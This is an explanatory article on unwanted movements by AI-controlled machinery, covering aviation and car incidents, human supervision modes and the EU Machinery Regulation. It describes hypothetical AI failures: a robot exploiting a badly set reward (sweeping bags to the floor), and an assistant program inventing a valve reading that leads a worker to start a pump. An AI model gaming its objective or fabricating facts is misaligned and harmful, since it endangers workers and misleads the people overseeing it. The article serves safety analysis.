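# Human supervision and test modes in machinery controlled by AI

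## What is spurious actuation, and who supervises a machine run by AI?

Spurious actuation is a physical action that a machine takes when the situation does not call for it. For example, a robot arm swings when it should stay still, or a valve opens in a plant that is running normally. Nuclear and oil engineers have studied the problem for decades because a single faulty sensor can shut down a whole process unnecessarily. The problem takes a new form in machines with a learned controller, which is software that learns how to choose commands from data or by trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers often cannot explain, even afterwards, why such a controller chose a particular command, so they rely on safeguards around it, including human supervisors and a separate test mode for setting up the machine.

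The example here is a robot arm that packs small bags into cartons. It closely follows a real case from *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), in which robots in a cell at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, had to pick transparent accessory bags from a pile and tuck each one into a box beside the product.

### From camera to gripper

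The Siemens cell had cameras on the wrists of two arms and another on its frame. Their images went to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns pictures and a written instruction into movements. The model's output passed to lower-level software, which drove the joint motors and the gripper. Motors and grippers are actuators, the parts that turn a command into physical effect.

These stages run at different speeds. In *ENPIRE* (2026), which describes eight unattended robot stations, the learned controller sets a new target 30 times a second and simpler joint controllers steer towards it 100 times a second. The Siemens arms take 500 commands a second, so the engineers wrote software to fill the gaps between commands sent at a slower rate.

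The learned part also works from slightly old images. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), a study of how such models handle new combinations of objects, uses a robot arm whose controller sends out ten joint targets a second. The controller computes the targets in batches of ten, which takes a little over 90 milliseconds, and the arm carries out eight before switching to the next batch. The images behind a batch are 0.2 seconds old when the first target goes out and about 0.9 seconds old by the eighth. If someone reaches into the bin during that time, the targets already computed for that batch won't reflect it.

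### Two kinds of error

If the packing arm closes its gripper on a glove that a worker left in the bin, the error is called spurious actuation. If the arm leaves a bag that is in plain view, or keeps moving when a hand enters the bin, the error is a failure to act.

Zhu and colleagues saw something like both. In 23% of the failed attempts, the robot grasped several bags at once and so carried unwanted items to the box. In 65%, parts of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, sometimes because the controller did not detect them and so did not push them down. The match is only approximate because one attempt could contain several errors, and the percentages come from only two trials with a bin of 30 bags each.

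Nuclear regulators formally make the same distinction. The *Common Position on Spurious Actuation* (2017), from the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), a group of several national regulators, defines the term as "unintended operation" by an instrumentation and control component or system. A note excludes failures on demand, where equipment does not respond when needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "spurious operation" and "spurious actuation" interchangeably, and its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) also has analysts treat the two errors differently. They consider the loss of a safety function in combination with normal operation or an accident already in progress, but they treat a spurious operation as an initiating event. The same reasoning applies to the packing arm, which can create a danger by starting unprompted but does harm by failing to stop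 only if something is in the way.

The oil and gas industry has finer distinctions, because its plants have separate safety systems whose only job is to shut the process down. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separate three levels:

- **Spurious operation:** one element of the safety system activates without a real demand, as when one sensor beside the packing arm reports a hand that is not there.
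- **Spurious trip:** the safety system carries out its whole protective function without a demand, and the arm stops.
- **Spurious shutdown:** part or all of the process halts, here the packing line.

An error at one level does not always reach the next. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, in its entry *Spurious Failure*, reproduces an international definition ("failure triggering an action in an untimely manner") with the remark that such a failure does not necessarily cause a trip. If the arm stops only when two sensors agree, a false report from one of them will not stop it.

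An unneeded protective stop therefore counts as spurious actuation, even though it looks harmless. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list its consequences as lost production, wear from stopping and starting, extra risk during the restart, and operators losing trust in the system. The actuation can also be a hazard itself, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes spurious activation as a "safe failure", while OREDA, the offshore industry's reliability database, classes it as critical because of the lost production.

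The slides also describe false demands, which are probably the older problem most similar to a learned controller's mistakes. For example, a fire detector mistakes a reflection of the sun for a flame and shuts the plant down, even though no component has broken. The packing arm makes a similar error when it mistakes a glove for a bag.

### Why fewer of one error often means more of the other

The packing arm might close its gripper only when its software estimates at least a 90% chance that a single bag lies between the fingers. Raising the threshold to 99% would make the arm pick up fewer gloves and double bags but leave more good bags in the bin. Lowering it would do the reverse. A threshold for stopping involves the same trade-off, because a scanner that halts the arm at the faintest sign of a hand will also halt it for a shadow.

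Adding equipment can produce the same trade-off. A pipeline might have two shutdown valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. If each valve fails to close on 1% of demands, and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. But either valve can close by mistake, so unwanted stoppages double. In general, if a protective action needs *k* votes out of *n* channels, the system still acts when needed if up to *n* − *k* channels fail to vote, and it doesn't act needlessly if there are up to *k* − 1 false votes. Designers like two out of three because it tolerates one missing vote and one false vote, whereas one out of two tolerates one missing vote but no false votes.

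The catch is shared causes. For two-out-of-three voting, Lundteigen and Rausand's approximation for the rate of spurious trips from internal failures is

6 [(1 − β)λ]² × *T* + βλ

where λ is the rate of false activations per channel, *T* the repair time and β the share of false activations that hit all channels together. Put in some illustrative figures: one false activation per channel in ten years, eight hours to repair, and a tenth of them from a shared cause. The second term then accounts for more than 99% of the spurious trips. Three copies of one learned controller looking at the same image would be close to the worst case, since they would tend to make the same mistake at the same moment.

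Robot monitors, which are software that watches a learned controller and raises an alarm when the task is going wrong, face the same trade-off. On a physical robot handling cups, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm. It missed all four failures on the first cup, where the attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. With so few attempts, the statistical interval barely includes what guessing would achieve.

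Some monitors react to anything unfamiliar. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, objects that this makes people take over from a robot that was coping well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by raising an alarm only when a run of unfamiliar observations coincides with high uncertainty about what to do next. This cuts false alarms but misses failures that show only one of these signs. Even so, the method was more accurate and faster than the alternatives across five test environments. Better evidence can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed failures, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. For the packing arm, that evidence might come from another camera angle, since Zhu and colleagues traced a large proportion of their failures to poor views of the objects.

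### Safety functions, safe states and operating modes

Stopping the arm when a hand enters the bin is a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned controller can direct the arm's bag picking without being involved in the safety function. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that uses machine learning to decide how to stack a pallet, while the machine's design enforces fixed limits on size and weight, so a poor decision produces a badly stacked pallet that is still within those limits.

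The safe state is the condition a machine goes to when something is wrong. For the packing arm, it is standstill. This need not mean cutting all power, which would make a gripper that needs power to hold on drop its load. The Regulation treats both unexpected starts and falling workpieces as hazards to prevent, and it permits a stop that leaves the actuators powered as long as the machine monitors the standstill. The safe state can be harder to identify in a process plant. Closing a valve often protects the plant, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out that an unneeded closure at the outlet of a separator, a vessel that splits oil, gas and water, can create a hazard. MDEP even allows for cases where a component's move to its assigned safe state, triggered by conflicting commands, is itself the spurious actuation.

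Whether a movement is unwanted also depends on the operating mode, a selectable state that determines which commands the machine accepts and which protections apply. In automatic mode, the packing arm should move on its own. Engineers use test mode for setup, teaching and testing. It disables automatic operation, so the same movement would be an error.

### Fixed models and models that go on learning

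Most of the difficulty of checking a learned controller remains even if the controller never changes after installation. Its training data cover only some of the possible inputs, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision on the rest, as Mattiuzzo and colleagues note. A controller that keeps learning during operation is even harder to check, because its decision rule may have changed since engineers last tested it.

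Mattiuzzo and colleagues, who work for German occupational safety bodies, compare two versions of a driverless transport vehicle that learns better routes as it drives. In the first, conventional software adjusts the speed to avoid collisions, and they accept this under certain conditions. In the second, an opaque model that keeps learning sets the speed, and they conclude that no proven method exists for assessing the risk. They wrote in 2021, under the law that the Machinery Regulation replaces, but the technical distinction still holds.

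Many controllers are fixed while they run but are later retrained. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs, evaluated it, collected more data and trained it again, over three rounds. Each new version is a different controller, so test results for the old one apply only partly to the new one.

### Who supervises

There are three basic arrangements, and which of them suits a given machine is a question for later.

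Under approval, a person must consent before the machine acts. Nobody can consent to ten joint targets a second, so the packing arm's supervisor would have to approve a whole action, such as picking one bag.

Under veto supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The robot trials in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* worked roughly this way. An operator could end any attempt, and so could a separate safety layer.

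Under on-call supervision, nobody watches continuously and an alert summons a person. The Machinery Regulation describes such a role for autonomous mobile machines. Its "supervisor" receives information and alerts remotely and can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position.

The supervisor and the person in danger are often different people. The Regulation's definition of "operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, and a cleaner with an arm in the bin may be unable to see the screen where someone else is monitoring the robot.

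### What one error in a million amounts to

Suppose the packing arm's controller makes 10 decisions a second, and one decision in a million produces an unwanted command. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so

36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036 unwanted commands an hour,

or one in about 28 hours of running. The figures are illustrative, and no study cited here measured such a rate. If the errors were independent, an eight-hour shift would have about a 25% chance of containing at least one. A hundred such arms would together produce one every 17 minutes.

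In practice, errors come in clusters. Römer and colleagues explain that a learned controller can often handle a brief unfamiliar moment, but that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors that compound until it cannot recover. Errors also cluster when targets are computed in batches, since one bad computation can produce eight bad targets.

If unwanted commands always came in groups of eight, the same average hourly rate would mean one group in about 222 hours. A 40-hour trial would then have an 84% chance of containing none, compared with 24% if they came singly. A group could also turn a joint further than a single command. The safety layer in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* caps joint speed at 2 radians a second, so one bad command lasting a tenth of a second can turn a joint by at most 11 degrees. Eight in a row in the same direction can turn it by about 92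 degrees in less than a second.

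## Why do learned controllers make movements nobody wanted?

An unwanted movement usually starts before a command reaches the actuator, when the controller receives a false input, applies a bad rule to a true one, or sends a sensible command too late. Conventional controllers, whose rules engineers write by hand, are just as exposed to false sensor readings and delay. They also have close equivalents of a badly chosen objective and of drift, where the plant or product changes after engineers have set up the controller. Learned controllers are harder to check, because nobody wrote down a rule that people could read through to find the inputs that will cause trouble. Language models can also invent facts.

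Some of the best-documented accidents involved conventional software. Engineers wrote the rules for both aircraft systems described below, but these systems still show in detail how a false reading becomes a movement. A learned controller connected to the same sensors would have received the same false readings.

### False and noisy readings

Suppose the packing arm has a touch sensor in its gripper, and a damaged cable makes the sensor report contact when nothing is there. The controller's rule of closing the gripper on contact is sound, but the false signal makes it close on air or on a worker's sleeve. Noise can cause the same error repeatedly if the reading flickers across the threshold for closing.

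The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. According to the US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), MCAS acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to make it tilt the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS sent another nose-down command five seconds later.

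On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only in part, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

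Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS movements and rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. To check this, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched how pilots reacted, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one clear symptom to deal with. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

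The assumed pilot reaction time was three seconds, in line with US guidance, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots matched industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", The Jakarta Post (2019) reported. The investigators also criticised the lack of guidance on MCAS in flight manuals and training.

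A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft, with the same sensor fault, on its previous flight. They switched off the stabiliser motor after several unwanted movements. The problem returned when they switched it back on, so they switched it off again and completed the flight by hand. A crew could therefore stop the error, but Boeing was wrong to assume that one almost certainly would.

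Nobody on Qantas flight 72 had time to prevent the harm. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marking them as valid. The unit had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport investigators.

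The flight control computers compared the three units. If the angle reading from either of the first two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. That worked for a single spike, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pitched the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate, but the crew could respond only after the first people had been hurt.

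This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus had not found the flaw in its peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations or tests. Airbus was able to redesign the algorithm afterwards because engineers could find the 1.2-second rule and work out how the spikes got past it. A neural network has no such rule to correct, so its developers would have to retrain it or put a filter in front of it, and then check that the change had not caused other problems.

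### Scenes outside the training data

A learned controller can make an unwanted movement even when its sensor works properly. Suppose low winter sun comes through a factory window and makes a bright, crinkled reflection on the floor of the packing arm's empty bin. The training images show bags under ceiling lights and no reflections like this one. The network still turns the image into joint targets, because it produces an output for every image unless its developers have added a way to reject unfamiliar ones. If the reflection looks more like a bag than an empty bin, the arm reaches down to grasp a bag that isn't there.

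More data helps, but data on rare and dangerous situations is the hardest to collect. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, lists capturing "safety-related edge cases" among the difficulties with industrial data. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment.

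A robot can also make its own situation less familiar. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, point out that a robot's actions change its surroundings and therefore its next inputs, whereas a model working through a fixed set of texts or pictures doesn't affect what comes next. If the packing arm misjudges one grasp and scatters the pile, the next image may be even further from the training data. Their survey rated 324 models for handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. The ratings measure readiness for industrial use rather than how often the models fail.

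Hand-written rules have a similar weakness, but they are limited by what their designers imagined rather than by training data. Airbus's engineers, for example, had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. They could at least list the cases they had considered, whereas a camera image has far too many possible variations to list.

### Unwanted braking on US roads

There is a large public record of cars and trucks braking for things that are not there, which drivers call phantom braking. It can come from adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance continuously, or from automatic emergency braking, which should act only when a collision is close. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated both. Its investigations start with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to a deeper engineering analysis.

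In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. In a typical complaint described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car loses 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions. The agency said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

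Other investigations have gone further:

| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed 29 June 2026 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks, 2017–2022 | 347 | 24, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis opened 23 October 2025; questions sent to the maker 27 April 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened 17 January 2025 |
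| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | 1,294 (complaints to NHTSA only) | 47 (all sources) | Engineering analysis opened 15 April 2024 |

The truck and Honda cases still appear to be open. The counts come from different mixtures of complaints and company records, so they can't be used to rank the vehicles. The number of unwanted actions is also a poor guide to the harm. Tesla's total is about 75 times the truck total, but of the two, only the truck case includes crashes. Daimler, which makes the trucks, told the regulator that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and cut speed by five miles an hour.

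Complaint counts also depend on publicity. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The software updates Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may well have worked, but fading publicity could account for part of the fall.

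A software update can also fail to fix a problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's driverless cars, which had passed stopped school buses. This problem is the opposite of phantom braking, because the cars failed to stop when they should have. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software meant to prevent them.

The truck case offers the better clue about causes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) compares four braking systems sold on these trucks. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while OnGuard, on the same models and model years, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that the braking system, rather than the roads or drivers, was the cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asks Daimler how its system handles false targets, misaligned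 sensors and interference from other vehicles' radars. It also asks whether drivers must release the accelerator before they can override the braking by pressing it. A driver unaware of such a requirement could press harder and get no response.

Honda disputes part of the problem, suggesting that some customers did not understand the system's limits, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Many customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. NHTSA recorded the same disagreement over the CR-V and Accord. A maker that considers an action normal will not count it as an error, even if the driver behind has to brake hard.

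It is unclear how far these cases involve machine learning. The OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, describes the Tesla braking as driven by AI, but a machine wrote that summary. NHTSA's findings cover what the vehicles did but don't establish which parts of the software were learned. The cases are therefore good evidence about false detections but weaker evidence about learned controllers.

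### An objective that rewards the wrong thing

Developers often train a controller by trial and error, scoring each outcome. The controller then tends to do whatever raises the score, including things the developers never intended. If the packing arm earns a point whenever the camera sees an empty bin, sweeping the bags onto the floor earns the same point as packing them.

Smaller mistakes in the scoring are harder to spot. Suppose the arm gains 1 point for gripping a bag, loses *c* points for gripping anything else, and scores 0 for leaving the object alone. If the chance that the object is a bag is *p*, closing the gripper earns on average

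*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is above zero whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A developer who wants a fast packing line might set *c* at 0.1, since a wrong grasp wastes only a moment. The break-even point is then about 9%. A perfectly trained arm would close its gripper on an object that was nearly ten times as likely to be a glove as a bag. To make the arm wait for 90% certainty, the penalty has to be 9 points, and for 99% it has to be 99.

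More training does not fix this, because the arm already scores well on the measure used to train it. A test that uses the same scoring does not reveal the problem either. A controller that learns by copying people has a related weakness. If every recorded demonstration ends with a bag in the box, the data contain no example of a person looking into the bin and leaving everything where it is.

Conventional controllers can also follow a bad specification exactly, as MCAS did on both accident flights. But an engineer can read a specification and object to it, whereas the consequences of the score used to train a learned controller may only become visible once the machine moves.

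### Drift and continued learning

An unchanged learned controller can become wrong when the equipment it controls changes. For example, a controller might set the steam valve on a heater in a process plant. In its training data, opening the valve by a tenth raised the temperature by five degrees. Over a year, deposits build up inside the heater, and the same opening raises the temperature by only three degrees. A conventional feedback controller still works, though slowly, because it keeps opening the valve until the temperature reaches its target. A learned controller may also use feedback, but its training data never included a wide-open valve together with a low temperature, so its next command is hard to predict.

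CISA and its partners warn about this kind of drift and name changes to production processes as one source. For the packing arm, shinier plastic from a new supplier could cause it. The change can also be sudden, as when Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Some of the behaviour in its complaint and field data was consistent with that switch, but NHTSA did not call the switch the cause.

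The agencies recommend retraining on fresh data to correct drift, although engineers then have to test the controller again. A controller that learns while it runs can also learn to repeat its mistakes. For example, the packing arm might record any grasp that nobody interrupts as a success. On a busy shift, an operator lets it lift stray gloves out of the bin and throws them aside afterwards, because that is quicker than stopping the line. The arm records each glove as a success and picks up more of them the following week, even though no sensor has failed and the operator did nothing that looked dangerous.

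Self-tuning controllers existed long before neural networks and can go wrong in a similar way. However, they usually adjust a few known settings, which engineers can keep within limits, while a neural network may adjust millions of numbers that have no individual meaning to anyone.

### Delay

A command that was correct when the controller chose it can be wrong by the time it takes effect. The robot arm, for example, used images up to 0.9 seconds old, and a hand moving at one metre a second travels 90 centimetres in that time.

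Delay can also make a machine swing back and forth when nothing around it has moved. Suppose an arm is 10 millimetres to the right of its target, and at every step it corrects the whole error visible in the image. With up-to-date images, it arrives in one step. If each image is one step old, the arm moves 10 millimetres left and reaches the target, but the next image still shows the old error, so it moves another 10 millimetres left. Its position, measured from the target, then runs

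10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, …

and never settles. If the arm corrects only half the visible error each time, the swings die away. Control engineers have dealt with this trade-off between speed and stability for generations, and it applies equally to hand-written and learned controllers.

Learned controllers tend to increase delay because large neural networks take time to compute. CISA notes that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and that connections to cloud computers can add delay. The delay may also vary. A controller trained on images that arrive with a constant delay can start to overshoot when a busy communications network makes them arrive later, even if each image is accurate and the scene is familiar.

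### Language models that misread or invent

In the packing cell, a typed instruction can also lead to an unwanted movement. An operator who types "clear the bin" may want the arm to remove a glove, but the model may make it push out the whole pile. If the model turns words and pictures directly into joint targets, there may be no written plan for the operator to check first, so the misunderstanding may not be apparent until the arm moves.

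Developers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same instruction can lead to different outputs. Repeating an instruction may therefore not reproduce a mistake, and one successful trial is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed program.

An AI program can cause an unwanted movement by giving a person an invented fact to act on. Suppose a maintenance worker asks an assistant program whether a valve is closed, and the program answers yes without a reading from the valve. When the worker starts the pump, the machine follows a human command that the situation did not call for. A conventional controller can pass on a false reading, but it does not make up a plausible answer when it has no reading.

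CISA and its partners conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. This is their judgement about reliability, which they do not support with accident figures. A model that takes written instructions already drives the arms of the Siemens packing cell, though the agencies describe large language models as typical of business systems, well away from motors and valves.

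### Who has to report an industrial incident

The aircraft and car cases are public because authorities can demand the evidence. International aviation rules provide for a formal investigation after an accident. NHTSA's letter to Daimler requires the company to hand over braking logs, test results and complaints. If Daimler doesn't respond fully, it faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

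Since 2015, US employers have had to report a work-related death to the federal safety regulator within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours. Mines have their own regulator and rules. The general workplace rule applies only when someone is harmed in one of these ways, whatever software controls the machine. Under that rule, an employer does not have to report that a robot arm or a humanoid robot in a warehouse swung through an empty space, even if the same movement could have killed someone a minute earlier.

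CISA and its partners advise plants to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and decisions so that people can reconstruct what happened. But the guidance is voluntary, and the logs stay with the company. A count of published accidents would therefore leave out most of the harmless unwanted movements, which engineers would most like to know about before somebody gets hurt. Developers sometimes publish their failures anyway, as Zhu and colleagues did for the packing cell, but they choose what to measure and when to stop.

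## What do the law and official guidance require?

European law now has rules written with learning machines in mind, but most do not apply yet. The European Union's Machinery Regulation entered into force on 19 July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. A second regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to add AI-specific requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Cybersecurity agencies also offer voluntary guidance for industrial plants. The United States and Japan have binding workplace rules on unexpected machine movements, which apply equally to learned and hand-written control.

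### Which machines, and from when

The Machinery Regulation puts most duties on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks and build the machine to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III. These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must instead come as close to it as possible. This may matter for learned controllers, whose errors are hard to rule out.

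The Regulation covers industrial robots and many mobile work machines. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own laws. The Regulation also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory, so an experimental robot arm can be exempt from rules that apply to the factory version.

Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. An arm already in use keeps its status unless someone makes a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that adds a hazard or raises a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Replacing the packing arm's hand-written program with a learned controller could qualify, but retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start would not.

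### What the control system may do

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires control systems to be designed so that faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes do not lead to hazardous situations. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received the command. The control system may make errors as long as they aren't dangerous. The packing arm's manufacturer must make sure that a grasp at the wrong moment cannot injure a hand, but doesn't have to prove that the arm will never grasp a glove.

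The same section restricts learning. Once the manufacturer has set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. The arm may therefore learn to grip better, but not to move faster near people. The arm that learned to collect stray gloves is a harder case, because lifting an empty glove is harmless but lifting one that someone is wearing is dangerous.

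Three further duties apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The first is that the control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement space with fixed limits on each joint that hold whatever the learned controller commands. The defined task is much harder to enforce, because a device that checks whether a robot arm is packing bags has to recognise bags. Staying within the space also doesn't protect a worker whose hand is in a bin that the arm is supposed to reach into.

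The second duty is to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It covers only software-based safety systems. If the arm closes on a sleeve, the record should include what the hand-detection software decided, but need not include why the packing controller made the arm grasp. The data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision gives an injured worker or a union no access. A safety system that makes ten decisions a second would make 72 million in a 2,000-hour working year, and section 1.2.1 does not specify how much detail to keep about each. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions, required for all machines, runs for five years after each upload, so an investigator should at least be able to find out which version was running.

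Section 1.2.1 also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe. It does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly. For a neural network, the practical approach is probably to tighten the fixed limits around it first and retrain it later.

### Starting, stopping and watching

Under Section 1.2.3, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarts after any stoppage and to significant changes in operating conditions. But a machine in automatic mode may start, restart or change operating conditions without intervention, as long as this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

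That exception covers most of what a learned controller does. The packing arm may begin each pick without a person's approval, and it may resume by itself after a hand has left the bin. The safety of resuming depends on how reliably the machine detects that the bin is clear. If a learned model does the detecting, it is performing a safety function.

Annex III also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on a person pressing an emergency stop button. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a manufacturer who finds that a machine's arm might hit a worker has to remove the hazard or guard against it first. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Section 1.2.5 adds conditions for selecting operating modes, and section 3.2.4 adds conditions for remotely supervising autonomous mobile machines.

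Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Spending a shift watching a robot that almost never fails is monitoring of this kind. A manufacturer whose safety case depends on an alert observer would have difficulty reconciling the design with this principle, although it is not an outright ban.

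The section also asks manufacturers, where relevant, to make self-evolving machines communicate what they are going to do and why, in a form that operators can understand. A screen beside the packing arm could outline the next bag and the planned path, but explaining why the arm makes a movement is much harder, because a network that turns images into joint targets does not also produce reasons for them. A language model could write a fluent explanation, but it might have little to do with what caused the movement. CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control.

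### Can a fixed model be "self-evolving"?

Much depends on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. The phrase clearly covers a controller that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it also covers models that stop learning after development, as most machine learning models in use do.

Annex I, Part A, lists safety components and embedded systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must take part in assessing everything in Part A. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a set of draft minutes from April, confirms this. It also describes less strict rules for Part B, which includes devices for detecting people. Manufacturers of Part B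 products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading. In its view, the law addresses the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which remains after training ends, so even a "frozen" network would count. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming any, and it sells assessments of AI systems, so a wide reading would bring it business. Its technical point about unpredictability after training is still sound.

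A legal argument also supports Intertek's position. One ground for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods, and that uncertainty affects fixed networks too. Under a testing principle from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, continuously learning systems must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions. If manufacturers follow it, few will sell a safety function that keeps learning, so the narrow reading could leave Part A's AI entries covering almost no products.

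On the wording alone, though, the narrow reading looks stronger. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes by itself, and a frozen network does not. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they place the machine on the market. That language makes most sense for a machine that will change after it is sold.

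For the packing arm, the two readings would work out roughly as follows:

| Version of the arm | If fixed models count | If only continued learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model picks bags; a conventional scanner stops the arm | The three extra duties in section 1.2.1 apply, but the AI does not trigger a notified body | Neither applies |
| A fixed model detects hands and stops the arm | The extra duties and a notified body | No extra duties; a notified body may still be necessary if the detector is sold separately and no standard fully covers it |
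| A model that keeps learning detects hands and stops the arm | The extra duties and a notified body | The extra duties and a notified body |

The Commission is preparing a guide that might settle the question, but the chapter on AI is late. In November 2025, the Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) reported that a 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions would set up three drafting teams, with texts due by 12 January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running update from a company that sells compliance software, the expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The chapter on section 1.2.1 explains only that section's provisions on outside interference and the five-year log. The editorial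 group had not fully agreed on the AI text about ten weeks before the Regulation was due to apply.

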